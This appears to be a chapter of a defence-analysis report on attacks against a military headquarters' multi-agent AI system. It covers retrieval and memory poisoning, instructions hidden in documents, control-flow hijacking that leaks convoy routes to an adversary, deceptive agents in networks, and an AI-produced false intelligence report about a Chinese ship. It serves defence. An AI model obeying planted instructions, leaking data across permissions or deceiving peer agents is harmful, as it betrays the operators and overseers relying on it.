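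A military system can't ignore public sources, since they may carry the earliest report of an event. But mixing them with secret material can lead to serious mistakes. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open sources led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Such errors can happen by accident, but an adversary could also try to cause them.

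### How a planted document gets retrieved

The headquarters also keeps its own document store, and retrieval software selects which parts of it a model reads. The software converts the question and every document into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It then adds the documents closest to the question, say the top five, to the model's input. *ToxicRAG* (2026) explains that a planted document therefore has to be close enough to the question for the software to retrieve it, and also has to lead the model to the adversary's answer.

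A planted passage can score well simply by beginning with the question it targets, as in one variant of PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack that planted five passages for each question. A search that returns five passages may then return no genuine ones, leaving the model with nothing to contradict the false account. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) studies this displacement separately because it does harm before any model follows an instruction. *ToxicRAG* plants only one document per question and tests the attack on three sets of questions with four models and four retrievers. When only one of five retrieved documents is planted, the attack also depends on the model accepting the false account over whatever the other four contain.

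Poisoning attacks that often succeed in tests don't always work as well on real systems. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of the PoisonedRAG attack in which the success rate fell as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. Real systems also split long documents into chunks before storing them, and *Confundo* (2026) reports that earlier attacks worked only when documents were short enough not to be split. It presents an attack that works despite splitting, and warns that anyone who tests a system with the older attacks may see little effect and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

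A large store probably protects the headquarters less than its size suggests, because only documents that answer the same question compete for the five places. A division with 100,000 reports may have only three about a particular ford, so an adversary who plants false reports about that ford can exploit a data void in the headquarters' own files.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A hidden instruction can work even when everything else in the document is true, whereas a false story works only if the model treats it as true. ExecutiveGov describes experiments in which researchers used instructions hidden in outside content to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and to take over a smart-home system. The retrieval test by Lupinacci and colleagues used the same method.

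Limiting each agent's permissions keeps an agent that reads reports from revealing supply records it can't open, but an adversary can get around this limit with control-flow hijacking. Control flow is the order of a program's steps, which programmers fix in advance in ordinary software. In many agent systems, the coordinator's model chooses the next step after reading the latest results, so text inside a result can change which agent acts next and what it does. Yang and colleagues describe how an adversary can use this to pass outside content through honest agents until it reaches one with greater permissions.

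Suppose an adversary controls a mailbox at a partner force but nothing inside the headquarters. A routine message about a shared bridge arrives from that mailbox with an extra line, worded as an administrative request, asking for current delivery routes in the reply. The report reader has no access to the routes, but it includes the request in its summary, as any competent summariser would. The coordinator reads the summary and gives the supply planner the task of looking up the routes. The supply planner has access to them, and the task came from the coordinator in the usual format with a valid signature, so the planner looks them up. The coordinator then adds the routes to the reply.

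The officer approves every order, but a reply to a partner is not an order, so the officer may never see it. Nguyen and colleagues identify the division of labour as the weakness, because when one agent prepares the details of an action from untrusted text and another carries it out, the second lacks the context to check them. A delegation record that limited the task to the condition of the bridge would allow the route database to reject the lookup.

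### False entries in shared memory

The partner's message caused harm within a single exchange. If the report reader had saved the request to shared memory, it could have come up again whenever somebody wrote to that partner.

Attacks on agents' memory go back at least to AgentPoison in 2024. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses a later attack, MINJA, in which the adversary is an ordinary user who can only send queries. MINJA's developers claimed to have planted their false entry in over 95% of attempts, with an attack success rate above 70% on most datasets. The 2026 paper describes the conditions of those tests as largely idealised.

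A memory poisoning attack succeeds only if an agent writes the malicious entry, the software retrieves it for a later task, and the model acts on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures how often malicious entries get into memory and then, only for those that do, how often they influence later behavior. The overall success rate is the product of the two rates. If 80% of attempts plant an entry and half of those entries change a later answer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time, so reporting only the 80% would make the risk look twice as high.

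In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the memory software retrieved planted entries for 90–95% of later queries close to the attacker's goal, but for only 3–8% of distant ones. A false note about the northern bridge could therefore go unretrieved through months of routine work, then appear when a decision depends on the bridge. Entries meant to trigger an action appeared harder to plant than entries that changed the agent's preferences.

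An agent's ordinary performance is a poor guide to how well it resists poisoning. The ten agents in *MemPoison* (2026) completed 91–97% of their tasks correctly with clean memory, yet poisoned memory moved 55–67% of their responses towards the attacker's target. Entries from other agents or from tools did more damage than entries from users, which is a concern for a headquarters where seven agents write to one memory.

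*MemoryDojo* (2026) reported lower and far more variable figures. It planted poison in the first session of a series and measured how often memory software such as Letta and Graphiti retrieved it in later tasks, and how often the agent then did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory software and model | Retrieved the poison | Did what the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Letta with GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 15.1% |
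| Letta with GPT-5.6-Luna | 72.2% | 46.3% |
| Graphiti with GPT-5.4-mini | 38.1% | 0.3% |

With Letta, the GPT model retrieved the poisoned entries less often than GLM but did what the attacker wanted three times as often. The agent's model and the model that manages the memory were both changed, so the comparison can't show which one made the difference. The headquarters would have to test its own combination and retest it after replacing either part, because a new model might act on an entry that the old one had not acted on for months.

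### Labels that survive summarising

The false post about enemy armour succeeded partly because the report reader's summary didn't say it was a public post. Any later summary can lose a source label in the same way if the label is just words in the text. Ordinary software should attach the label and copy it to whatever an agent produces from that item, even if the model never mentions the source. The order system can then reject a draft order that rests only on unverified material.

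The simplest rule is to give each summary the label of its least reliable source. If one report in ten is unverified, a summary of ten randomly chosen reports has a 65% chance of being labeled "unverified", and a summary of twenty has an 88% chance. Staff will soon ignore a warning that appears on most summaries.

Labelling each statement separately avoids this problem, but the model then has to match every statement to a report. It may match them wrongly, and a hidden instruction could make this more likely. Either kind of label also slows the response, because a true warning that first appears on a public channel has to be confirmed before any trucks move.

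### Keeping data from becoming instructions

The easiest protection against prompt injection is to put markers around outside text and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. This helps, but the model still processes everything as one text, so an adversary can keep trying different wordings until one works.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses ordinary software to keep instructions separate from untrusted data. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts values such as a place or a time. The program runs as written, so a sentence in a document cannot add a step. The software also tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks both before every use of a tool. This technique, called information-flow control,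 limits where data can go and doesn't depend on recognising malicious text.

In the headquarters, the officer's request for a reply about the bridge would produce a program with no step for looking up routes. If another request legitimately needed the routes, the software would still stop them from reaching the partner, because the routes would be labelled for the division's staff only.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the CaMeL defence on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks. A system with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system without it. That reduction of about one-twelfth seems modest for office work.

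Limiting what a report can trigger may hinder intelligence work more than other tasks, because intelligence depends on following up what reports contain. If a patrol mentions an unfamiliar vehicle, the threat assessor should be able to request a picture of it, even though nobody planned that step. The headquarters could let untrusted reports trigger extra reading, such as a search for imagery, but never an order, a release of information to a partner or a change in permissions. An adversary could still waste analysts' time with false leads, but that is much less serious than a leaked convoy route. Somebody also has to write the rules on who may receive which information, and revise them whenever a partner joins or leaves.

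CaMeL doesn't check whether a document is true. The false sighting of armour would pass through it, since "northern bridge" is a valid entry in a field for places.

### Writing to memory and expiry

All seven agents in the headquarters can write anywhere in the shared memory, but few of them need to. The report reader could write only to an area for unverified material, and the movement tracker only to the file of tracks. The supply planner would read only from a third area, reserved for confirmed entries.

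A person or a program then has to decide which entries count as confirmed. Filters that look for suspicious wording are a poor choice. The MINJA paper reports that existing filters, including Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, did not stop the attack because the planted entries looked like plausible, harmless reasoning. An officer would do better, but checking 300 entries a day at one minute each would take five hours. The headquarters could have the officer check only the entries that might lead to an order and leave the rest in the unverified area.

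Expiry times limit how long a false entry can mislead anyone. A vehicle sighting might expire after six hours and a stock count after a day, but a note about a minefield has to last until somebody clears the mines. The expiry period should start at the original observation. If it starts when an agent last saved the information, the movement tracker could read a false sighting just before it expires, save an updated track and keep the error in memory for another six hours.

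Expiry also removes true entries. If the headquarters lost contact with its patrols overnight, it could have no information about the enemy by morning, so marking an entry as out of date is safer than deleting it. Expiry does not undo conclusions that other agents have already drawn from a false entry.

### Independent sensors

Labels, permissions and expiry can limit the effect of a false sighting, but they can't show whether there is armour near the bridge. To find out, the headquarters needs evidence that did not come from the adversary. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, recommends relying on different, independent kinds of sensor so that an attack on one channel does not disable the whole system.

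A ship's navigator can check the satellite position against radar or water depth, although the open ocean offers few landmarks. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* proposes communications satellites and mobile phone masts as other ways to find position. The headquarters could likewise send a drone to photograph the bridge. If it has 40 alarming reports a day and enough drones to check eight, it should start with those that would move trucks or troops, since a mistaken move takes hours to reverse.

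The two sources also have to be independent. AIS normally broadcasts the position from the ship's own satellite receiver, so an AIS track can't confirm a GPS position. The same problem can arise inside the headquarters, where the imagery analyst identified a blurred column of vehicles as armour after reading the report reader's note. The analyst provides an independent check only if it has to describe the picture before it can open the note.

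## Judging when agreement between agents counts as evidence

The headquarters coordinator treats a threat as established once three intelligence agents report it. This rule makes sense if the agents have examined different evidence. If they have all read the same note, the second and third reports add no evidence, but the officer cannot tell this from the screen.

### What three reports are worth

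Suppose that before any report arrives, there is a 1% chance that enemy armour is moving towards the northern bridge, or odds of 1 to 99. Each report is ten times more likely if the armour is there than if it isn't. One report multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 99, which is a probability of about 9%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 1,000, which gives about 91%. If all three repeat one source, the probability is still only about 9%, and an officer who takes it to be 91% has been misled by false corroboration.

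Staff seldom know whether reports are independent, and even a small chance that they share a source can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose an agent reports armour 50% of the time when it is there and 5% of the time when it isn't. If there is a 10% chance that the three reports share a source, the probability that armour is present drops from 91% to about 24%. Even a 1% chance lowers it to 68%. When no armour is present, three independent agents would all report it only once in 8,000 cases, so three matching false reports usually come from a common source.

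### How one claim spreads

A claim can spread whenever one agent's output becomes part of another's input. According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), claims spread as agents take what others wrote as a starting point, repetition makes a claim look better supported, and the software stores unverified claims and supplies them again later.

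An agent can also depend on a claim without repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if the agent's conclusion would not hold without that claim. The supply planner's draft order for 40 trucks may never mention armour, but the trucks would be needed only if the sighting were true. Searching the messages for the word "armour" would miss this dependence.

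Xie and colleagues describe the spread of the claim with an epidemic model. In each round of messages, every neighbour that holds the claim has one chance to pass it on to an agent. For a fully connected group, the model fitted the experiments best when each attempt had a 37% probability of success. An agent with three such neighbours would then have a 75% probability (1 − 0.63³) of adopting the claim in the next round. Agents that had adopted it dropped it at a rate of only 2.5% per round.

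A false claim held by a few agents spreads at first if β × ρ > δ, where β is the chance that an agent passes it on, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ measures how densely the agents are linked. If every agent has the same number of neighbours, ρ is that number. With six fully connected agents and the fitted rates, β × ρ is 0.37 × 5 = 1.85 and δ is 0.025. Removing a few links would still leave β × ρ far above δ, but making agents check claims before using them would lower β and raise δ.

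### Chains, stars and full connection

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, all messages go through a central agent, the hub. With full connection, every agent reads every other agent's messages. In Xie and colleagues' fitted model, a false claim eventually reached all the agents in a star, 98% of them with full connection and 92% in a layered chain. The hub is dangerous because it repeats any claim it accepts to every other agent, and a coordinator is often the hub.

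Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, found much less spread with a newer model. They gave one of six grok-4.3 agents a false claim about a self-contained fictional question. In a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, an average of 0.67 neighbours adopted the claim directly. This rose to 1.33 with four neighbours and 1.67 with five. Agents that received the claim adopted it a third of the time in every layout, so extra links increased its spread only by exposing more agents.

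Niu and colleagues let the claim finish spreading on 12 of their 36 questions. It reached 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% in the two denser layouts. Spread was nearly total in the other experiments, and the difference could come from the models, the tasks or the rules for exchanging messages, so an assessor can't apply either set of percentages to a different system.

Niu and colleagues show mathematically that if each agent divides a fixed amount of influence among its neighbours, adding links does not change whether a false claim starts to multiply. Shared memory works differently because every agent that reads a note receives it at full strength.

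Cutting links also makes it harder for agents to correct one another. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how errors and corrections spread among six GPT-3.5 agents. They made one agent give a wrong answer to 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer to 500 questions that the group had got wrong. They then checked whether the group's answers changed. Linking the agents in a chain reduced the influence of the wrong answer by up to 19% compared with linking every agent to every other. But full connection increased the influence of the right answer by 10.5% compared with a chain. The group was most accurate with a moderate number of links.

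These percentages are changes in a weighted index, not in accuracy. The index gives less weight to agents with many links, which makes dense layouts look safer than they were, so the raw difference was probably larger. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and a newer one might be better at rejecting a neighbour's mistake.

The harm a deceptive agent does depends on its position in the network as well as the number of links between agents. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four different models play a game with the highest payoff when all four cooperate. One player always promised to cooperate and never did. The honest players cooperated 50% of the time when everyone could read everyone's messages. In a star network, where the other players are linked only to a central hub, they cooperated 28% of the time when the hub was honest and 13% when the hub was the deceiver.

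Much of that drop may not be due to deception. In a star network with no deceiver, players who knew they could see only some of the messages cooperated 24% of the time. When El Mir and colleagues restricted the messages without telling the players, cooperation was 88%. That version also left out the number of players, so the disclosure wasn't the only difference. The game rewards coordination and has no fact to check, so it shows how a deceiver at the hub can disrupt a group, but not how often the deceiver could make the group believe a false report.

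### The Byzantine limit

Computer scientists have studied groups with unreliable members since long before language models. In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved a limit on how many such members a group can tolerate. The limit became famous two years later through a story about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. A "Byzantine" member may do anything, including tell different members different things. If f members are Byzantine, the group needs at least 3f + 1 members for the honest ones to be sure of agreeing. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two Byzantine members, and tolerating three requires a group of at least ten.

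In the smallest case, three agents must agree and one is bad. Agent A tells B to move the trucks, but C tells B that A said to leave them in place. Either A gave two different orders or C is lying, and B can't tell which. A fourth agent gives B another account to compare, so B can accept the two that match over the false one.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- No more than f members are bad at any time.
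- Messages arrive within a known time, and each recipient knows who sent them.
- Honest members follow the agreed procedure exactly.
- Members can misreport what others told them, because messages carry no signatures.

The limit changes if we change the last assumption and suppose that nobody can forge a signature. C then can't misreport A's order, and honest members can agree even when three of seven are bad, provided messages still arrive on time. This is another reason the message signatures in the headquarters are useful. Both versions guarantee only that honest members reach the same decision, and that they follow the sender if the sender is honest, so they could all still be wrong about the enemy.

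The headquarters has four intelligence agents and requires three to agree, which is the rule's minimum for tolerating one bad member. But all four run on the same model, so a single backdoor could corrupt them all. If the model is sound but all four accept the same false post, none of them is Byzantine, because they all follow the procedure. They can then agree on a false statement without violating the theorem.

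The rule also gives no protection after the vote. A single supply planner turns the threat judgement into a draft order, so one bad planner can corrupt it. In the river-crossing example, one sentence from the threat agent was enough to move the trucks. Protecting every stage against one bad agent would take four versions of each of the seven agents, or 28 in all, and the versions would have to fail independently.

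*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical results do not apply to language-model agents, because their answers vary from run to run, their reasoning is opaque, and the number of corrupted agents can grow as an infection spreads. The spread of infection is a serious problem, since a group that starts within the limit on corrupted agents may exceed it hours later. Variable answers are less of an obstacle, because ordinary software can treat each model's answer as its vote and count the votes exactly as the procedure requires.

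Models often fail to agree when left to negotiate among themselves. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 fully connected agents to settle on a number that one of them had started with, no matter which. With no malicious member, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Merely warning the larger of the two models tested about possible malicious members reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

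Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Most failures were stalemates, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid number. Groups with up to three malicious agents were within the classical limit, so a conventional program could have reached agreement. Both models were small (8 and 14 billion parameters), and larger ones might negotiate better. A stalemate is safer for the headquarters than a false order, but it would be enough for an adversary who only wants to delay the trucks.

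### Trusting confidence or checking the answer

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for agents to decide whom to believe. In one, agents gave more weight to answers whose senders claimed high confidence. In the other, called Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scored its neighbours' answers itself, discarded up to three that scored below its own, and reconsidered its answer in light of the rest. The malicious agents gave poor answers and claimed total confidence.

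Each group below had seven fully connected agents, four of them strong. In the GPT-5.6-sol group, the other three were all malicious. In the remaining groups, two were weaker but honest and one was malicious. The figures are the shares of maths problems answered correctly before and after the exchange.

| Strong model | How agents chose whom to believe | Strong agents | Weaker honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
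| GPT-5.6-sol | Claimed confidence | 100% → 10% | None |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Own checking | 100% → 93% | None |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Claimed confidence | 78% → 0% | 62% → 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Own checking | 74% → 67% | 67% → 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | Claimed confidence | 68% → 47% | 44% → 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | Own checking | 68% → 72% | 42% → 55% |

Agents that trusted claimed confidence gave up correct answers for wrong ones, even when they ran on one of the best models available. A coordinator should therefore never weight an agent's report by its stated confidence. Checking prevented most of the damage, but the GPT-5.6-sol agents would still have done better working alone. Discussion helped weaker agents most, because they had more to learn from the others.

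The GPT-5.6-sol group withstood three malicious members out of seven, one more than the classical limit allows. This does not contradict the theorem, because each agent could check the mathematics itself instead of relying on how many others agreed. An agent can't work out by reasoning alone whether there is armour at a bridge, so in intelligence work the score would mostly reflect how plausible a report sounds. A capable adversary would write plausible reports, whereas the malicious agents in the experiment only repeated a weak model's answers.

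Checking also takes many model calls. Each agent needs one call for its first answer and two more in every round, so seven agents and six rounds take 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls, compared with seven for asking each agent once. The layout must also give each agent more neighbours than the number of worst answers it may discard, so an agent that may drop three needs at least four.

### Checkers that fail together

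The headquarters might add checkers to catch errors. Suppose it has five, each of which misses 10% of bad orders, and it blocks an order if at least three object. If the checkers err independently, a bad order passes only when three or more miss it, so about 0.9% of bad orders pass, compared with 10% for a single checker.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that something misleads all five together, such as a false entry in shared memory. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The total failure rate becomes 5% plus 0.9% of the remaining 95%, or about 5.8%. Adding four more checkers would cut the 0.9% from independent errors to below 0.1%, but no number of checkers can bring the total below 5% while the common cause remains.

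Testing the checkers one at a time won't reveal that their misses share a cause. If five checkers each missed 10% of bad orders, and half of those misses came from a common cause, their individual results would look the same as those of independent checkers. But the group would pass a bad order about 5.1% of the time instead of 0.9%. Testing all five on the same cases would reveal the difference. With 200 planted errors, a tester would expect about ten that all five missed, whereas five independent checkers would almost never all miss the same one.

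Yang and colleagues warn that such a pattern of agreement does not show what caused it. Two agents may agree because they share a model, a prompt or a retrieval system, or because an adversary controls both and coordinates them through messages that look ordinary, so reading the messages may not settle the question. Staff can stop treating the two agents as separate evidence before they know the cause.

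### True statements and a false belief

An adversary can also mislead a group without telling it anything false. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) selected true social media posts about six real news events and arranged them to suggest a connection the posts did not establish. Language models then acted as analysts and explained what had happened. They accepted the suggested connection in an average of 74.4% of attempts for eight commercial models and 70.6% for six open-weight models. Rates for individual models ranged from 42% to 92%.

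Asking several analysts gave little protection. A separate AI judge that could read the original posts as well as the analysts' conclusions did slightly better than a majority vote, but the false claims still got through more than half of the time. The analysts had worked separately, but they made the same mistake because they had read the same selection of facts.

The paper also claims that better reasoning makes models easier to mislead, but its evidence is mixed. Asking two small models to reason step by step raised the success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. But among the commercial models, GPT-4.1 adopted the claim 66% of the time and its smallest version 86%, and the newest Claude model tested was by far the most resistant. Some of the target claims were unverified rumours, so not every adopted claim was known to be false. Most of the models are now old, and all the experiments were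 simulations.

In the headquarters example, the adversary might make sure the report reader sees fuel tankers driving north, engineers inspecting the northern bridge and an armoured unit leaving its barracks. Each report is true and correctly labelled with its source, but the tankers are on their usual run, the bridge inspection is routine and the armoured unit is going to an exercise in the east. If the adversary would have shown the same facts whether or not an attack was coming, the reports are equally likely in either case, so the probability of an attack stays at 1%.

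Source labels can't solve this, since they are all correct. It would help if the threat assessor separated what somebody observed from what it inferred, because the officer would then see that nobody had reported armour near the bridge. It could also list what else should be happening if the attack were real, such as ammunition moving forward, and request a search for it, since the adversary did not choose what that search would find.

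### Whether more agents improve checking

Adding agents helps most when their errors are independent. Niu and colleagues calculate that if each agent is right 65% of the time, it takes 17 independent opinions for a majority to be right 90% of the time. In a discussion, unlike a vote, an agent may also learn of evidence it would never have found itself. This is why the weaker agents improved in the experiments with self-checking.

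A majority vote also magnifies whatever each agent is most likely to do. If three agents are each misled 74% of the time, a majority is misled 83% of the time, even if they err independently. Adding more such agents would raise that figure. A headquarters may not know whether material designed to deceive will mislead each of its agents more or less than half the time.

When agents discuss a question, a link that carries useful evidence can also carry a false claim. In one of Niu and colleagues' worked examples, with 32 agents, each agent needs 16 neighbours to reach 90%. But if agents adopt claims too readily, no layout with that many links can stop a false claim from multiplying. They also cite studies in which debate did not consistently beat a simple vote, or even asking one model several times and taking the most common answer.

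Much of this conflict disappears if the agents answer before they talk. Ordinary software can collect each agent's first judgement, lock it, and only then let the agents read one another's work. The first answers provide the vote, and the discussion can still bring out something that one agent noticed. If several agents change their minds, the officer should see both sets of answers. A change adds evidence if a new photograph prompted it, but not if the other agents' opinions did. Locking the answers does not protect against a false post that all the agents read before they answered.

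On this evidence, adding agents is a poor general defence against deception. It works well against scattered mistakes, such as a misread table, and it can help when the agents can verify an answer. It does little against a false source and can make that source look better supported.

### Different models, sources and layouts

The kind of diversity that helps depends on what the agents share.

| What misleads the agents | Different models | Different sources | Separate first answers |
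|---|---|---|---|
| A backdoor or blind spot in one model | Helps | Little help | Little help |
| A false post that all of them read | Little help | Helps | Little help |
| One agent's bad summary | Little help | Helps if agents read the originals | Helps |
| True facts chosen to mislead | Some models resist better | Helps if the adversary did not choose them | Little help |

A mix of models can catch more bad orders than copies of the best model, even if some of the models are weaker. If three copies of the best model each independently miss 10% of bad orders, and there is a further 5% chance that something misleads all three, a majority vote misses about 7.7%. Replacing two of the copies with other models that miss 15% but err independently lowers this to about 5.9%, even though the remaining copy still has the extra 5% chance of being misled. The mix is no longer better if the replacements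 miss more than about 18%.

This calculation assumes fully independent errors, which is optimistic because developers train their models on much of the same public text. In the game with a deceiver, El Mir and colleagues found that some model families stopped cooperating after a betrayal while others kept trying. This difference in behaviour does not show that the models would make different mistakes about a patrol report, so the headquarters has to measure that on its own material. Each additional model also needs its own supplier checks, tests and updates, and enough computing power on a classified network.

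Drawing on different sources matters more when an adversary is feeding the group false information. The coordinator should count original sources instead of agents, so that four agents relying on one post count as one report. Software can do this if every statement keeps its source label. Xie and colleagues built a similar layer that traces each claim back through the messages to its origin, and it kept a false claim from taking over the group in at least 89% of runs. Tracing can't reveal that two accounts belong to the same adversary, so sources that one person could plausibly control should also count as one.

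It is harder for an adversary to make physical evidence match a false post. Hatami and colleagues describe how the faint hum of the electricity grid in an audio or video recording can help confirm when and where it was made. The method needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, which is too long for a device that protects a power line and must react within 4 milliseconds, but a truck order can wait that long. However, a recording made far from any power line may contain no hum, so the headquarters could not require this evidence for every report.

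## Estimating the effect on intelligence and supply

A false report that gets past every check does harm only if somebody acts on it. A test might show that an attack misleads the threat assessor in 60 of 100 runs, but a commander can't tell from that figure whether the result would be a wasted patrol or an artillery unit without shells.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong decision

To estimate the harm, the assessor works out which decision would change, how long the change would go unnoticed, whether the unit could undo the resulting action, and what it would rely on in the meantime.

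Many wrong answers do not change any decision. In the river-crossing example, the battalion has 900 shells and first expects to fire 750, so a false count of 800 makes no difference. A false count of 1,900 also makes no difference at first, but when the forecast rises to 1,200, it hides a shortage of 300. The assessor looks for the point at which a wrong number would change an order, and then for everyone who could alter the number by that much.

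The delay before discovery matters because some actions soon become hard to stop. If trucks are due to leave four hours after a false sighting, staff who discover the error after two hours have wasted some planning, but if they discover it after six, the trucks have already been driving for two hours.

Any estimate of the delay in detection also assumes that someone is monitoring the system. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so the proportion may not hold for the rest. But where nobody monitors a system,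 the assessor must assume that an attack will continue until its effects become obvious.

Some actions are easier to undo than others. Trucks can turn round, but a shell can't be called back once it has been fired. A leaked convoy route can be only partly undone, since the convoy can take another road but the enemy keeps whatever else the leak revealed.

Supply staff might fall back on a fixed daily delivery to each unit, based on last month's use. The figures have to come from records that the attacker could not reach, or the fallback plan could also be false. Intelligence work may have no such fallback. The 20 people who used Maven to do the targeting work of 2,000 could not do the same work by hand if they stopped trusting the system.

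### The Chinese cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, revealed that the report was false and that its author had used AI to produce it.

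Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives one of the fuller accounts of CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo.

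The analyst then used AI again, this time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in this format. The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, but it made the chatbot's answer look like ordinary intelligence work.

Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials checked the report against the original data and found that the data did not support the identification of the cargo, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

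The story rests on four unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch responded to CNN, and that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The ship's name and the exact date are not public.

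Outlets that retold the story also disagree on details. Israel National News attributes the remarks that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war" to one source, whereas The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to different people. The Indian Express also credits "more experienced analysts" with catching the mistake, while most other accounts mention only officials. This last difference matters for planning, because a headquarters that relies on experienced analysts to catch errors has to keep some on duty.

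These accounts describe an error and do not allege an attack. One analyst used a chatbot and then used AI again for the write-up, and people passed the claim on from there, so the accounts do not describe a multi-agent system.

### What the case shows about deliberate deception

The officers who received the report had no obvious way to tell why it was wrong. If an adversary had caused the chatbot's mistake, the officers would have seen the same familiar format and alarming conclusion, and would probably have begun the same preparations. The case is therefore good evidence that a false statement from an AI system can set an armed operation in motion before anyone checks the statement against its sources. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through on the way.

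The case is not evidence that an adversary could have caused the mistake. To cause it deliberately, an adversary would have had to falsify the manifest, plant public information about the ship for the chatbot to find, or tamper with the chatbot. Each would have required access or preparation, and the planted material would also have had to outweigh whatever the signals intelligence indicated.

The way officials caught the error may not work as well against deception. They compared the report with the original data, which is a sound test for a hallucination because the data are genuine and only the model's answer is wrong. If an adversary had falsified the manifest, the comparison would have confirmed the false claim, and officials would have needed evidence from another source, such as the port where the ship loaded or an inspection by another country.

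An adversary can also choose when to send a false report, and would pick a time when the claim is plausible and urgent. The false report about the ship arrived at such a time, though the analyst had not planned it, because it concerned nuclear components and came during a war over Iran's nuclear programme.

### A shortage that builds slowly

Supply failures can also develop gradually. Suppose three units each use 100 tonnes of fuel, ammunition and food a day, and the available trucks can carry exactly 300 tonnes a day. Each unit keeps a reserve of 100 tonnes, enough for one day. An adversary plants reports that lead the supply planner to raise the first unit's forecast to 130 tonnes, and the planner fills that request first because the unit seems to face an attack. The other two units get 85 tonnes each from the remaining 170. They draw the missing 15 tonnes a day from their reserves, which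 run out in just under seven days (100 ÷ 15).

For most of that week, very little looks wrong. The trucks are full and the total delivered is still 300 tonnes. A breakdown or a bad road could easily explain a delivery 15% below what a unit asked for. An alarm at headquarters for deliveries more than 20% short would never go off, but an alarm for reserves below half would go off on the fourth day.

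The damage also depends on how the planner shares out a shortage.

| Rule for sharing 300 tonnes | First unit receives | Each other unit receives | Other units' reserves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the first unit's request first | 130 | 85 | 6.7 days |
| Cut every request by the same proportion | 118 | 91 | 11 days |
| Give no unit more than 100 while another is short | 100 | 100 | Indefinitely |

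Equal shares defeat this attack completely, but they leave a unit short when its request is genuine. If the first unit really needed 130 tonnes a day, it would be 30 tonnes short each day and exhaust its reserve in just over three days. A commander who expects real demand to vary a lot may therefore prefer to keep the first rule and have someone confirm any request above the usual level.

If staff discover the false forecast after four days, they can repair all the damage without extra trucks. The first unit has 120 tonnes it didn't need, and the other two are each 60 tonnes short. On the fifth day, the first unit uses its surplus and receives nothing, so the others get 150 tonnes each and recover 50. On the sixth day, the first unit uses its last 20 surplus tonnes and receives 80, which leaves 110 for each of the others. All three then have full reserves again.

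After ten days, the loss can't be fully reversed. The reserves ran out during the seventh day, and each of the two units has since gone without about 50 tonnes of supplies it needed. Later deliveries can refill the stores, but they can't make up for the shells a unit held back while it was under attack.

### A cancelled convoy

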